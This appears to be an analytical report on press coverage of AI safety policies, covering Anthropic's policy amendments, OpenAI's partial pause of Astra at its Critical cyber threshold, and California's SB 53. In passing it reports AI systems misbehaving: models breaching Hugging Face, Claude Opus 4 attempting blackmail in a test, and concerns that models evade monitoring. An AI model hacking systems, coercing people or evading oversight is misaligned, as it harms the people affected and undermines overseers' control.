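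Thomas had the opposite complaint, that almost nobody would discuss whether version 3.0 was a good policy. He said he could name three significant complaints about it himself and predicted that none would appear on X. He asked people to criticise the vague parts of the roadmap and run experiments to test the methods in the Risk Reports. He thought the new policy was an improvement, though he felt something like grief for the original idea of precise thresholds with concrete consequences.

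Thomas works for Anthropic, so he had an obvious interest in moving the conversation away from a broken promise, but the news coverage supports his point. Apart from TIME's interview with Painter, the reports contained almost no assessment of the new text.

Holden Karnofsky, who had led the rewrite, defended it on different grounds. He argued that the policy had always been open to revision, and that binding commitments are a mistake when a company knows too little to choose them well. He also said the angry reaction showed that people had wrongly treated revisable plans as unbreakable promises.

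The first part of that defence is literally true. Anthropic had reserved the right to amend the policy from the beginning, and Thomas said Karnofsky had been consistent about this. But other employees had made the commitments sound firmer. When a critic complained in an earlier discussion that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, replied that they were "very clear" and that the critic evidently had not read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who had questioned Anthropic's security in 2025, said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. Thomas conceded that he and others had presented the commitments as more ironclad than they were, and called this poor judgement.

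Habryka's position shows that the two sides disagreed more about the original promise than about the decision to drop it. He thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he also thought people should hold the company accountable for making promises that others relied on, for example in deciding whether to work there. Mowshowitz largely agreed. He welcomed Anthropic's honesty and preferred an open withdrawal to a quiet edit just before a launch, which is close to what had happened in May 2025.

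TIME's headline reported the most important change, and a list of missing categories would not have made up for omitting it. Mowshowitz's argument that wording matters less in a flexible policy is weaker. Loose wording makes it harder to catch a company breaking its rules, but it also makes definitions more important, because a term such as "highly capable" now determines when the remaining promises apply. Later events also support Thomas, since detailed complaints about the text led Anthropic to revise it, while the headlines did not bring back the pause.

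### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic amended the policy four times in just over three months. It published a redline with each amendment.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated research; a statement that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers |
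| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | New threshold for automated research; fewer employees need receive fully unredacted Risk Reports |

In version 3.1, Anthropic addressed two points readers had raised, including the ambiguous word "progress". This version took effect the day before Mowshowitz published his detailed post, which still analysed version 3.0. Anthropic announced on its website that neither update significantly changed the policy's substance, but wrote in the policy's changelog that the new definition involved "some substantive changes".

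The second update partly filled the gap that Mowshowitz had noticed in the competitor table. In version 3.4, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer in situations the table does not cover. Anthropic decides for itself whether to pause and does not promise to do so.

Version 3.3 lowered the damage required to meet the weapons threshold but raised the ability required of the model. Under version 3.0, a model had to significantly help a capable team make a weapon whose damage could go "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Mowshowitz had called this a very high threshold. Under version 3.3, the damage need only be comparable with COVID-19 or worse, but the model must be able to replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists throughout the weapon's design and deployment, for a team that already has millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates.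 A model that only sped up the specialist's work would have been more likely to count under the old wording. Anthropic wrote in its summary that the new threshold would "better track the threat model of concern", without indicating either change.

In version 3.4, Anthropic set two ways to cross the research threshold. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if AI progress reaches double its previous pace, probably because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, so the gain would be 81-fold (nine times nine) rather than 18-fold.

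This definition leaves out an important case, in which automated research greatly speeds up Anthropic's work but other sources of progress slow down and the overall pace does not change. Anthropic explained in the changelog that it would not treat the threshold as crossed in that case, because it wants to detect runaway improvement. That aim is coherent, but the definition also affects when Anthropic's promises to delay take effect, since they apply only to highly capable models and Anthropic intends the research threshold to match that category.

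The same version narrowed an internal check. Anthropic had promised to share unredacted Risk Reports with all its regular-clearance staff, and had pointed out that employees could object if the public version hid too much. It now has to share them with at least 200 employees, while the rest of the regular-clearance staff receive a minimally redacted version. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information as reasons for the change.

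The amendments seem to have attracted much less attention than the February rewrite. One small blog published *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: What Version 3.1 Actually Means*, which called version 3.1 the fourth update, although it was the fifth. News outlets sometimes covered the roadmap. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported on a revision of 19 October, in which Anthropic planned a policy proposal on how quickly AI research should proceed. A plan with a date is easier to report than a new definition of "novel". That day Anthropic also removed a goal from the roadmap because the company had met it early. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it had built an automated system to search for jailbreaks in its biological-weapons filters and compared the results with those of outside participants in its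 bounty programmes.

Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as the current policy on 2 December.

### The statement in November

On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety published the statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It mainly accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to give up its unilateral commitments to pause. By 24 November, Hiscott and Hendrycks counted more than 1,000 signatures. The center had criticised the February decision at the time in its *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, which called it the removal of a core safety commitment and, like CNN, covered it alongside the Pentagon dispute.

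Twelve days after the statement, Anthropic announced a delay. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported for CNN that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Amodei might extend the six-week delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. One purpose of the delay was to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, for which Anthropic's framework has no separate threshold.

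Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, connected the announcement with growing criticism from AI safety specialists, whom Anthropic once counted as its closest allies. This doesn't establish that the statement caused the delay. The delay also wasn't the pause Anthropic had promised in 2023, which could have covered training as well as release. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wanted it to go more slowly. He presented Anthropic's measures as voluntary steps he hoped to formalise later.

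In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Six weeks is a short time to test that prediction, and Anthropic's shares rose on the news. He covered Amodei's essay within two days in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), again going through it section by section.

The table below applies the reading test to the February rewrite. The first three questions are about thresholds and safeguards in version 3.0. The fifth covers only unannounced changes, excluding the dropped pause commitment, which every source reported. The sixth is about the conditions for a delay. An extra column shows how each source treated the Pentagon dispute.

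| Source | Names a threshold | Explains the capability | Names a safeguard | Compares versions | Finds another unannounced change | Gives conditions for a delay | Pentagon dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perrigo, TIME | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Duffy and Eadicicco, CNN | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | Link "not clear" |
| Engadget | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | Suggests a link |
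| Shapero, The Hill | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | Describes it separately |
| Semafor | No | No | No | Yes | No | No | Not mentioned |
| Mowshowitz, both posts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with one error | Mentioned, but not as a cause |

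## OpenAI's Astra pause and the highest cyber threshold, August 2026

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced this the next day, along with a pause on some work on the model. OpenAI had never rated a model Critical before. A few weeks earlier, other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. In February, Anthropic had withdrawn its best-known promise to pause, but OpenAI still had a written rule to stop development at a certain point, and Astra was the first model that might have triggered it.

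### The rule for a Critical model

Under the April 2025 framework, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks of every severity from them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal.

Once a model crosses that line, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". To end the halt, OpenAI only has to decide what adequate protections would be, but a separate rule requires it to have them working while it develops a Critical model. These safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

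In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet specified that standard. It referred readers to appendices with examples of suitable protections for High models, but not for Critical ones. It wrote that it expected to update the framework "before reaching such a level with any model", though it did not promise to. OpenAI did not meet that expectation, and the 2025 text was still in force when Astra approached the threshold.

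### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI announced stricter controls on 7 August, including isolated test environments, tighter limits on Astra's access to networks and tools, and monitoring of every use of the model as an agent. It paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet these requirements. Much of that work was reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI gave more detail in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on 18 August and in *Path to Astra* on 1 September.

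| Work held back | When | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which leading models could execute code or reach the internet | Immediately after the breach | OpenAI reviewed them one by one, and some resumed |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, after the breach | Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls |
| Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements | From 7 August | A significant number of workloads were still on hold on 18 August |
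| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | On hold on 18 August | Restarted on 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | On hold on 1 September | No date given for restarting |

The two-week pause got the most attention, but according to OpenAI's September account, it followed the breach and gave the company time to secure its training systems. OpenAI's clearest response to the finding about Astra was to restrict work that did not meet the new controls.

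### Whether a partial pause was enough

OpenAI did not "halt further development" if that means stopping all work to improve the model. On 18 August it wrote that "some Astra training and evaluations" met the new requirements, which meant they could continue.

OpenAI has two possible defences. One is that the halt requirement did not yet apply. On 7 August, OpenAI had concluded only that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. The framework requires extra protections for a model that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, but it requires a halt only once a model reaches that threshold. OpenAI publicly confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, four days after restarting its large training run. This defence is consistent with the text, but it makes the rule weak. A company could keep training during the weeks between suspecting that a model is Critical and confirming it, which may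 be when a halt is most useful.

The other defence is that OpenAI had already done what was needed to end a halt. It published a list of stricter controls the day after reaching its conclusion about Astra. If that list counted as a Critical standard, the halt could have lasted less than a day, but OpenAI did not call it one. On 18 August it wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements over several weeks, and that Astra work now needed its strictest level of security. It did not say when, or whether, its Safety Advisory Group had accepted those requirements as the missing Critical standard.

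There is also a practical argument for a partial pause. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new secure environments first, and a complete halt might have delayed the tests it needed to find out how dangerous Astra was. That is a good reason to write a more precise rule, but the clause OpenAI had written used the word "halt". None of its three posts mentioned the clause, so readers who relied on them would not have known to compare the pause with it.

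### "Slow down" instead of "halt"

OpenAI gave the story to Axios first. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would "slow down development" until it had the right safeguards, "as required by the company's preparedness framework". This usefully told readers that the framework restricted development as well as release, which OpenAI had left out of its post. But Axios replaced "halt" with "slow down". Readers who saw "halt" might have wondered why some work was continuing.

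The Axios article quoted a full sentence from Anthropic's policy about the danger of pausing alone, but nothing from OpenAI's framework. Like several outlets in February, it left out Anthropic's qualification that this situation had not yet arisen.

In *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, published that day in The Next Web, Constantin (2026) gave both definitions of a Critical model, listed OpenAI's new controls and reported that the company was halting Astra work that fell short of them. This was accurate, but she also treated the most disputable point as settled when she wrote that the steps "follow the framework's rules for a model this capable".

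Constantin also gave an earlier example of the framework having an effect, writing that OpenAI had tightened controls "in June" as its models neared the "top bar" for biology. OpenAI's post dated this to June 2025 and said the models were approaching High, not Critical. A reader of Constantin's account would have thought OpenAI had been close to a Critical rating two months earlier.

In the general press, The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) opened by reporting that OpenAI was pausing "some internal work". In the page's description for search engines, the wording was that OpenAI "pauses development" of Astra, without "some". Muncaster (2026) kept "some" in his headline for Infosecurity Magazine, *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*.

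Smaller newsletters were not necessarily more careful. A week after the announcement, X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) ran a headline stating that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold. OpenAI had not yet said this, though it proved correct in September. The Signal (2026), a daily newsletter, wrote that OpenAI had "stopped its own next model at the gate", but its next sentence described a slower release and tighter internal access. It also recommended a post published that morning in which, by The Signal's description, Mowshowitz asked about OpenAI's training of the models involved in the breach, a different problem from the rule on Critical models.

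### Pauses, halts and a standoff

OpenAI's second announcement, on 18 August, produced broader headlines. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) correctly connected the pause with the breach in her Fortune headline, but the headline implied that all training had stopped. A photo caption in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) said that OpenAI "halts frontier training", although smaller-scale training continued.

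*OpenAI Paces the Frontier*, a newsletter post from the same day, was more precise, describing a pause in "some training". It explained that this was new because OpenAI's earlier delays, including those of the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 and of GPT-4 for seven months, had affected release rather than training. The post also noted that the pause might not affect Astra's release, which matters for readers who took the announcement to mean that the model was too dangerous to sell.

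The next day, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presented the pause as a story about competition. Anthropic had just published a 186-page report and said that, with the safeguards described there, it would not need to pause its most capable models. Axios called this a bit of a "script flip", since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious of the two. That is a fair point about the companies' reputations, but it does not help a reader judge whether OpenAI followed its own policy.

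Axios also quoted Sam Altman as saying that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", and took this as a signal that Astra was showing signs of misalignment. Altman's words do not establish that. OpenAI's stated reasons for the pause were Astra's hacking ability and the breach by other models. In September it called Astra its "most aligned model to date", which is evidence against Axios's reading, though it is the company's own assessment.

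Constantin's second article described the computing power needed for OpenAI's new monitoring as "a fifth of the machine, spent watching the machine". OpenAI estimated that the monitoring needed extra computing power equal to about 20% of what it used to run the monitored models, which is much less than a fifth of the company's total.

### How much of the framework dated from 2023

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that most of OpenAI's safety framework "dates back to 2023". Constantin wrote the same evening that most of it "dates to December 2023" and that OpenAI said it no longer suited the systems the company was building. Axios repeated the date the next day.

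OpenAI first published the framework in December 2023, as it noted on 7 August, but the version in force had "Version 2" and "15th April, 2025" on its first page. *OpenAI Paces the Frontier* gave the 2025 date. The parts that applied to Astra were a mixture of old and new.

| Part | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical, by finding flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in all software | Does so in many hardened critical systems |
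| Critical, by planning attacks | Carries out novel attacks from a broad goal | Much the same |
| Rule on development | Continue only if safeguards bring the score down to High or below, with some room for safety work | Halt until OpenAI has specified protections that meet a Critical standard |
| Who decides | Leadership, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Much the same |

The claim is therefore reasonable for the general idea of a Critical cyber threshold and for the chain of command, but wrong for the halt clause, which OpenAI wrote in 2025. "Most" is also hard to defend for the document as a whole, because the 2025 rewrite made other changes, including the five criteria for tracking a risk and the separate reports on safeguards.

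OpenAI had revised its rule for Critical models 16 months before the Astra case tested it. Dating the rule to 2023 changes how the rewrite appears, because it makes the rule sound as if it was written before models could do any of this.

One of the 2025 edits may have made the rating possible. Under the 2023 wording, Astra would have had to find exploits in all software to qualify by the first route, which is almost impossible to demonstrate. OpenAI's newer wording, "many hardened real-world critical systems", is easier to meet, as Mowshowitz had wanted in 2023. The column describing the risk still refers to exploits "for all software", apparently left over from the older version.

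### Astra's release

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that some of the test material might have been in Astra's training data, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model, and found two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led trials, Astra also built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

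These are strong results, but a browser and an operating system do not clearly count as "many" critical systems, so the rating depended partly on OpenAI's judgement. If OpenAI was wrong, it erred on the side of caution, because a Critical rating brings stricter requirements.

In the same post, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk and that it could release Astra on these terms:

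- Most users would get a model that refused more requests for help with hacking. On OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- Monitors would check the model's reasoning and actions and could stop a task that seemed unauthorised.
- A small group of testers would get the advanced cybersecurity features first. OpenAI would then extend access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for people who defend computer systems.

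OpenAI did not mention the Safety Advisory Group or say who had approved the release. It was still testing its safeguards with a new round of attacks, and it promised more detail in a system card at launch. The 2025 framework already allowed OpenAI to release a Critical model with adequate safeguards, so the company did not need to invoke the framework's clause about reckless rivals.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) led with the restrictions and warned users that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. It also reported that Astra represented a "critical" cybersecurity risk under the framework. Like Fortune in 2025, Axios did not clearly distinguish a model's capability from the risk that remains after safeguards. OpenAI considered that remaining risk acceptable.

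Mowshowitz was more worried about one of the safeguards. In *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026), published on 7 September, he called Astra's "lack of monitorability" alarming and promised a separate post on it. Monitorability is how well people or other AI systems can tell what a model is doing from its written reasoning. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on that reasoning, so they are less useful if the model can do dangerous work without writing it down. They would still have some value, because they also check the model's actions and internal activity. But the concern bears directly on whether OpenAI's safeguards were sufficient, which was the condition for releasing a Critical model.

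By 11 September, GPT-6 Astra was on the market and in heavy demand. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) reported for Android Authority that Altman had used a staff meeting to discuss a joint voluntary safety pause with rival companies. OpenAI had also stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because it was short of computing power. The article called this a "double-pause". Within five weeks, "pause" had referred to a halt in training, a possible agreement between companies and a stop on new subscriptions.

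### The rewrite since August

OpenAI described the rewrite modestly, writing on 18 August that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework and needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current one. Axios, reporting from a press briefing that day, wrote that OpenAI said it planned to rewrite the document. eWeek went further, saying that OpenAI admitted its rulebook was outdated and was "rewriting the whole thing".

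OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework yet. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was "working on a framework to codify these practices". In early November, the newest entries on OpenAI's *Safety* news page were about other subjects, such as a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads.

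The September proposal suggests how the rule for Critical models might change. Under the 2025 text, a model has to reach a threshold before OpenAI must halt. If OpenAI adopted the proposal, it would need a written argument before every large training run, whatever the model's rating. That could be stricter, because training would not continue by default, or looser, if OpenAI's own staff judged the argument and no fixed threshold remained. OpenAI called full safety cases, the structured arguments used in industries such as aviation, an "aspirational north star", so it had not promised to produce them.

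OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, again with no sign of a new framework. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that month, covers isolated environments during research and protections for both internal use and public release, but it does not replace a rule about when the company must stop.

The Frontier Governance Framework from May is not the promised rewrite either. When introducing it, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

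### Whether the incident made reporters read the framework

The breach and the finding about Astra brought the framework far more attention than a routine revision would have, and gave reporters a reason to look at clauses that had been hypothetical. After the breach in July, for example, Nolan wrote a fuller account for Fortune of the High cyber safeguards.

The August coverage is weaker evidence of close reading. Constantin defined Critical, a clear improvement on the news reports of 2023, almost none of which defined a risk level. But OpenAI's announcement included the full definition, so she could have written hers without opening the framework. The halt clause is a better test because the announcement omitted it. Axios came closest when it reported that the framework required a slowdown, but it misstated how strict the rule was, and its later statement about 2023 suggests that it had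 not compared the two versions.

The incident seems to have made reporters more interested in what OpenAI was doing than in what it had promised to do. That is understandable, since the pause was more newsworthy than a clause from the previous year. But the clause was only one line long, and quoting it would have shifted the story from OpenAI's caution to the more useful question of whether the company had been as cautious as it promised.

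The table compares OpenAI's posts with same-day reports from Axios and The Next Web. It omits the questions about earlier versions and unannounced changes because there was no new framework to compare. The last column shows how each source described the limits on development, replacing the question about exceptions.

| Source | Names a threshold | Explains the capability | Names a safeguard | Limits on development |
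|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 7 August | Yes | Yes | Yes | Pause on Astra work that misses the new controls |
| Axios, 7 August | Yes | No | Yes | Framework requires OpenAI to "slow down" |
| Constantin, The Next Web, 7 August | Yes | Yes | Yes | OpenAI's steps "follow the framework's rules" |
| OpenAI, 18 August | Yes | No | Yes | Two-week pause; largest run on hold; some Astra work allowed |
| Axios, 18 August | Yes | No | Yes | Two-week pause; largest run on hold; many Astra workloads paused |
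| OpenAI, 1 September | Yes | Yes | Yes | Large run restarted; some smaller runs on hold |

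## How framework details reached officials

Most news reports on Astra left out the clause requiring OpenAI to halt development, but officials had other sources. The framework was online, OpenAI had been briefing governments about it since 2023, and researchers and campaign groups regularly compare such policies. So an article published before an official acted did not necessarily influence that official. Sorting evidence of influence into three grades helps to separate the good from the bad.

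| Grade | What the evidence is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | An official document cites the article or clearly refers to it | The author may have added the reference to a decision already made |
| Echoed | An official raises the same point soon after the article | Both may have learned of it from a company or an expert |
| No trace | The documents searched contain neither | Officials don't record everything they read |

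The clearest case of politicians citing reporters' work is a letter from British parliamentarians about the missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It referred to questions that Fortune's journalists had put to Google. No comparable citation has turned up for an article about the wording of a clause in a safety framework.

### What news coverage can change

The best experimental evidence on the effects of news coverage comes from King, Schneer and White's *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017). They recruited 48 mostly small American outlets, 33 of which took part in the main experiments. In each experiment, two to five outlets agreed to write about the same subject. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, then randomly chose which week the articles would run. They did this 35 times between October 2014 and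 March 2016, across eleven policy areas such as immigration, climate and education.

On the first day, the articles increased the number of Twitter posts about the policy area by 19.4%. Over the week, they added about 13,000 posts, equal to 62.7% of an average day's volume. The effect had mostly disappeared by the sixth day.

Because the timing was random, this is strong evidence that even small outlets can get people talking. But King and colleagues counted posts rather than hearings or votes. Their policy areas did not include technology, and they excluded breaking news, which covers most articles about a new framework. The effect was also brief, whereas the British letter appeared more than four months after Fortune's first report.

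*The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power* (Walgrave and Van Aelst, 2006) reviewed 19 studies of whether news coverage changes which issues politicians deal with. Almost half found a strong effect and four a considerable one, while three found a weak effect and four hardly any. Much of the disagreement came from differences in what the researchers measured. The studies that found strong effects measured "symbolic" agendas, such as the subjects of a president's speeches, while studies of laws and budgets found much smaller ones.

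The British letter was symbolic in this sense because it had no legal force. The California attorney general's reply to Fortune about the Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI was also symbolic, because it announced no action.

According to Walgrave and Van Aelst, coverage has more influence when the subject is new, when politicians could not otherwise observe the problem, and when one office is clearly responsible for it. It also helps if stories define the problem and point to a solution, and if several outlets keep covering it in the same way. Framework clauses are new and hard to observe, which should give the press some influence. But few outlets return to a disputed clause, and it rarely has an obvious solution, whereas a company can fix a missing report by publishing it.

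They also argued that politicians react to the news mainly because they treat it as a guide to public opinion. If so, a widely repeated headline will usually matter more to politicians than an accurate account of a footnote.

Outlets can also influence officials through other outlets. One study found that The New York Times affected the US Congress only indirectly, through ABC News. Close readings of safety frameworks have also spread to larger outlets. SaferAI's criticism of Anthropic's edit about insiders reached TIME, and Steven Adler's complaint about fine-tuning reached Fortune. An official who cites a magazine may therefore be repeating a point first made by someone with a much smaller audience.

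The review is 20 years old, and *Mass Media Effects and the Political Agenda* counted more than thirty further studies between 2005 and 2015. Van Aelst (2014), in *Media, political agendas and public policy*, argued that the media enable politicians, the public and others to respond to one another on "a limited number of core issues". Those issues are unlikely to include Anthropic's definition of a sophisticated insider.

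### The sources behind California's law

SB 53 is a good test because legislative staff listed their sources. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a 29-page analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, has 43 footnotes. Seven cite news articles, from The New York Times, The Washington Post, The Wall Street Journal, NBC News, Forbes and TIME. Their subjects include fake phone calls imitating Joe Biden, chatbots that secretly argued with Reddit users, and AI models that cheated at chess. None of the articles is about a clause in a company's framework, and no footnote cites a specialist newsletter, so the grade for coverage of frameworks is "no trace".

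The committee relied much more on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which nine of the footnotes cite, two of them in a letter from trade associations. Governor Gavin Newsom had commissioned the report from a group of experts after vetoing an earlier AI safety bill. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both that bill and SB 53, told the committee that he had "incorporated aspects" of the report into SB 53, according to a CalMatters hearing transcript.

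Some of those aspects are close to the details that newsletter writers discuss:

- **Breaches of a company's own policy.** The experts pointed out that releasing a model without following the company's safety policy might not break any law. The committee quoted this passage, and SB 53 protects employees who report false statements about a framework.
- **Internal use.** The experts warned that a capable model could get around oversight before its release. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.
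- **Help that people could get elsewhere.** The experts wanted policymakers to ask what AI adds to the risks of older technologies such as search engines. SB 53 leaves out information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model.

The last provision resembles the comparison with 2021 tools in OpenAI's biological clause, but that does not prove that legislators took the idea from OpenAI, and the committee credited the experts.

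The provision on internal use is a similar case. In December 2023, Zach Stein-Perlman noticed that OpenAI's release rule did not seem to cover use by its own staff. California addressed a related gap 21 months later, too much later for the provision to be attributed to his observation, especially since the committee named another source.

The committee described the test in which Claude Opus 4 threatened to blackmail an engineer four months after the story made headlines. Its footnote cites Anthropic's system card but doesn't show how the card reached the staff. They may have looked it up because of the headlines, or an advocate may have sent it to them.

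Wiener needed less clause-level detail than one might expect. In a press release on the California Senate website, he said that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments", and the committee noted that the bill set no particular standards for what a framework had to contain. Legislators could write such a law without knowing how OpenAI defined "High", as long as they knew that companies had frameworks and might abandon them.

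### Opponents, supporters and what they left out

The best-documented influence on SB 53's framework provisions came from its opponents. The Assembly committee wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", and listed the changes. Legislators dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also moved assessments of internal use out of public view and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Three trade associations thanked legislators for changing "the level of detail required" of a framework, in a letter that still asked for more amendments.

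No article about a framework has left a comparable record. Dropping the audits from SB 53 probably made journalists more important. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state would have to depend on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions" held by its attorney general. On that view, the press matters more for noticing violations than for influencing how the law is written.

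Members of the public can also report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers events such as deaths after a loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. A newsletter writer who found that a company had ignored a safeguard could not use this channel unless such an event had happened. Employees who manage safety risks are better placed, because SB 53 protects them when they report breaches of its disclosure rules to the attorney general.

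Anthropic supported SB 53, and the committee printed the company's letter. Anthropic told legislators that its Responsible Scaling Policy set out "how we evaluate and mitigate risks as our models become more capable". The printed letter does not mention that Anthropic had narrowed the policy's protection against insiders four months earlier. The company also warned that without the law, companies could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety programmes.

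Anthropic had no obligation to list its amendments in a letter of support, but the omission shows the limits of learning about frameworks from the companies that write them. A legislator who read only the letter would have learned that Anthropic's policy existed and that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar ones, but not that a company could quietly make its own policy less demanding.

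Other supporters, including the Midas Project, Redwood Research and Encode, could have supplied the details. These groups could give the committee their findings directly rather than through a reporter. But the list of supporters does not show what they told legislators about particular clauses.

### Newsletter writers and researchers in government

Dean Ball, who writes the AI newsletter Hyperdimensional, took a more direct route by joining the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in mid-April 2025, around the time OpenAI published its rewritten framework. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported his departure on 11 August and said he had played a large role in the administration's AI Action Plan. A National Cryptologic Foundation biography calls him the plan's "primary staff drafter", and the newsletter Statecraft introduced him in an interview as the plan's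 "organizing author".

Ball therefore had far more influence on policy than a newsletter writer could expect to have through articles. He was also in the White House when Anthropic changed its insider footnote, so he had the opportunity to bring framework details into government. But to show that he did, one would need to find such a detail in the plan or its drafts and connect it with him.

According to Republic World's *Who Is Dean Ball?*, Ball later announced that he would join OpenAI on 6 July 2026 to lead a team that helps the company's leadership shape frontier AI policy. Within 15 months he had worked for the White House, a think tank and a company that publishes a safety framework.

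Researchers have made similar moves. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment on how to carry out SB 53, discloses that Michael Chen, one of its writers, now works at California's Office of Emergency Services. That office receives incident reports and the confidential summaries about internal use. Sophie Williams also worked on the report. She and Freund thanked a Michael Chen, probably the same person, for comments on their analysis of Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

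The state office that handles companies' reports employs someone who helped write a detailed study of the law and who had probably also commented on a close reading of Anthropic's policy. His employment there is better evidence of a direct route to officials than any newspaper citation. He would not need to read TIME to learn that Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment. But his employment does not show what he does in his new job, and the Carnegie report does not attribute any official decision to him.

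The same list shows how hard it is to separate experts from companies as sources. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the group whose report shaped SB 53, and contributed to the Carnegie study before moving to Anthropic. Ball was one of the study's advisers. An official who hears about a clause from an independent researcher may be talking to a former or future employee of the company that wrote it, though that does not make the information wrong.

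Singer and colleagues describe the approach behind SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. They write that California still has to decide, among other things, which companies the rules should cover, how to sort incident reports, and how detailed a framework should be.

In the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI and its critics disagreed about when a safeguard applied. If California required companies to state the conditions for every safeguard, officials could check compliance without first having to interpret the wording, but companies might respond by promising less.

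Officials in Washington have similar material available. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares state bills with the EU AI Act and company frameworks up to June 2026, a kind of comparison that news reports rarely contain. The paper warns that disagreements over definitions "may seem small" but have often held up legislation. Its publication doesn't prove that anyone in Congress has used it.

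### New York, Illinois and the White House

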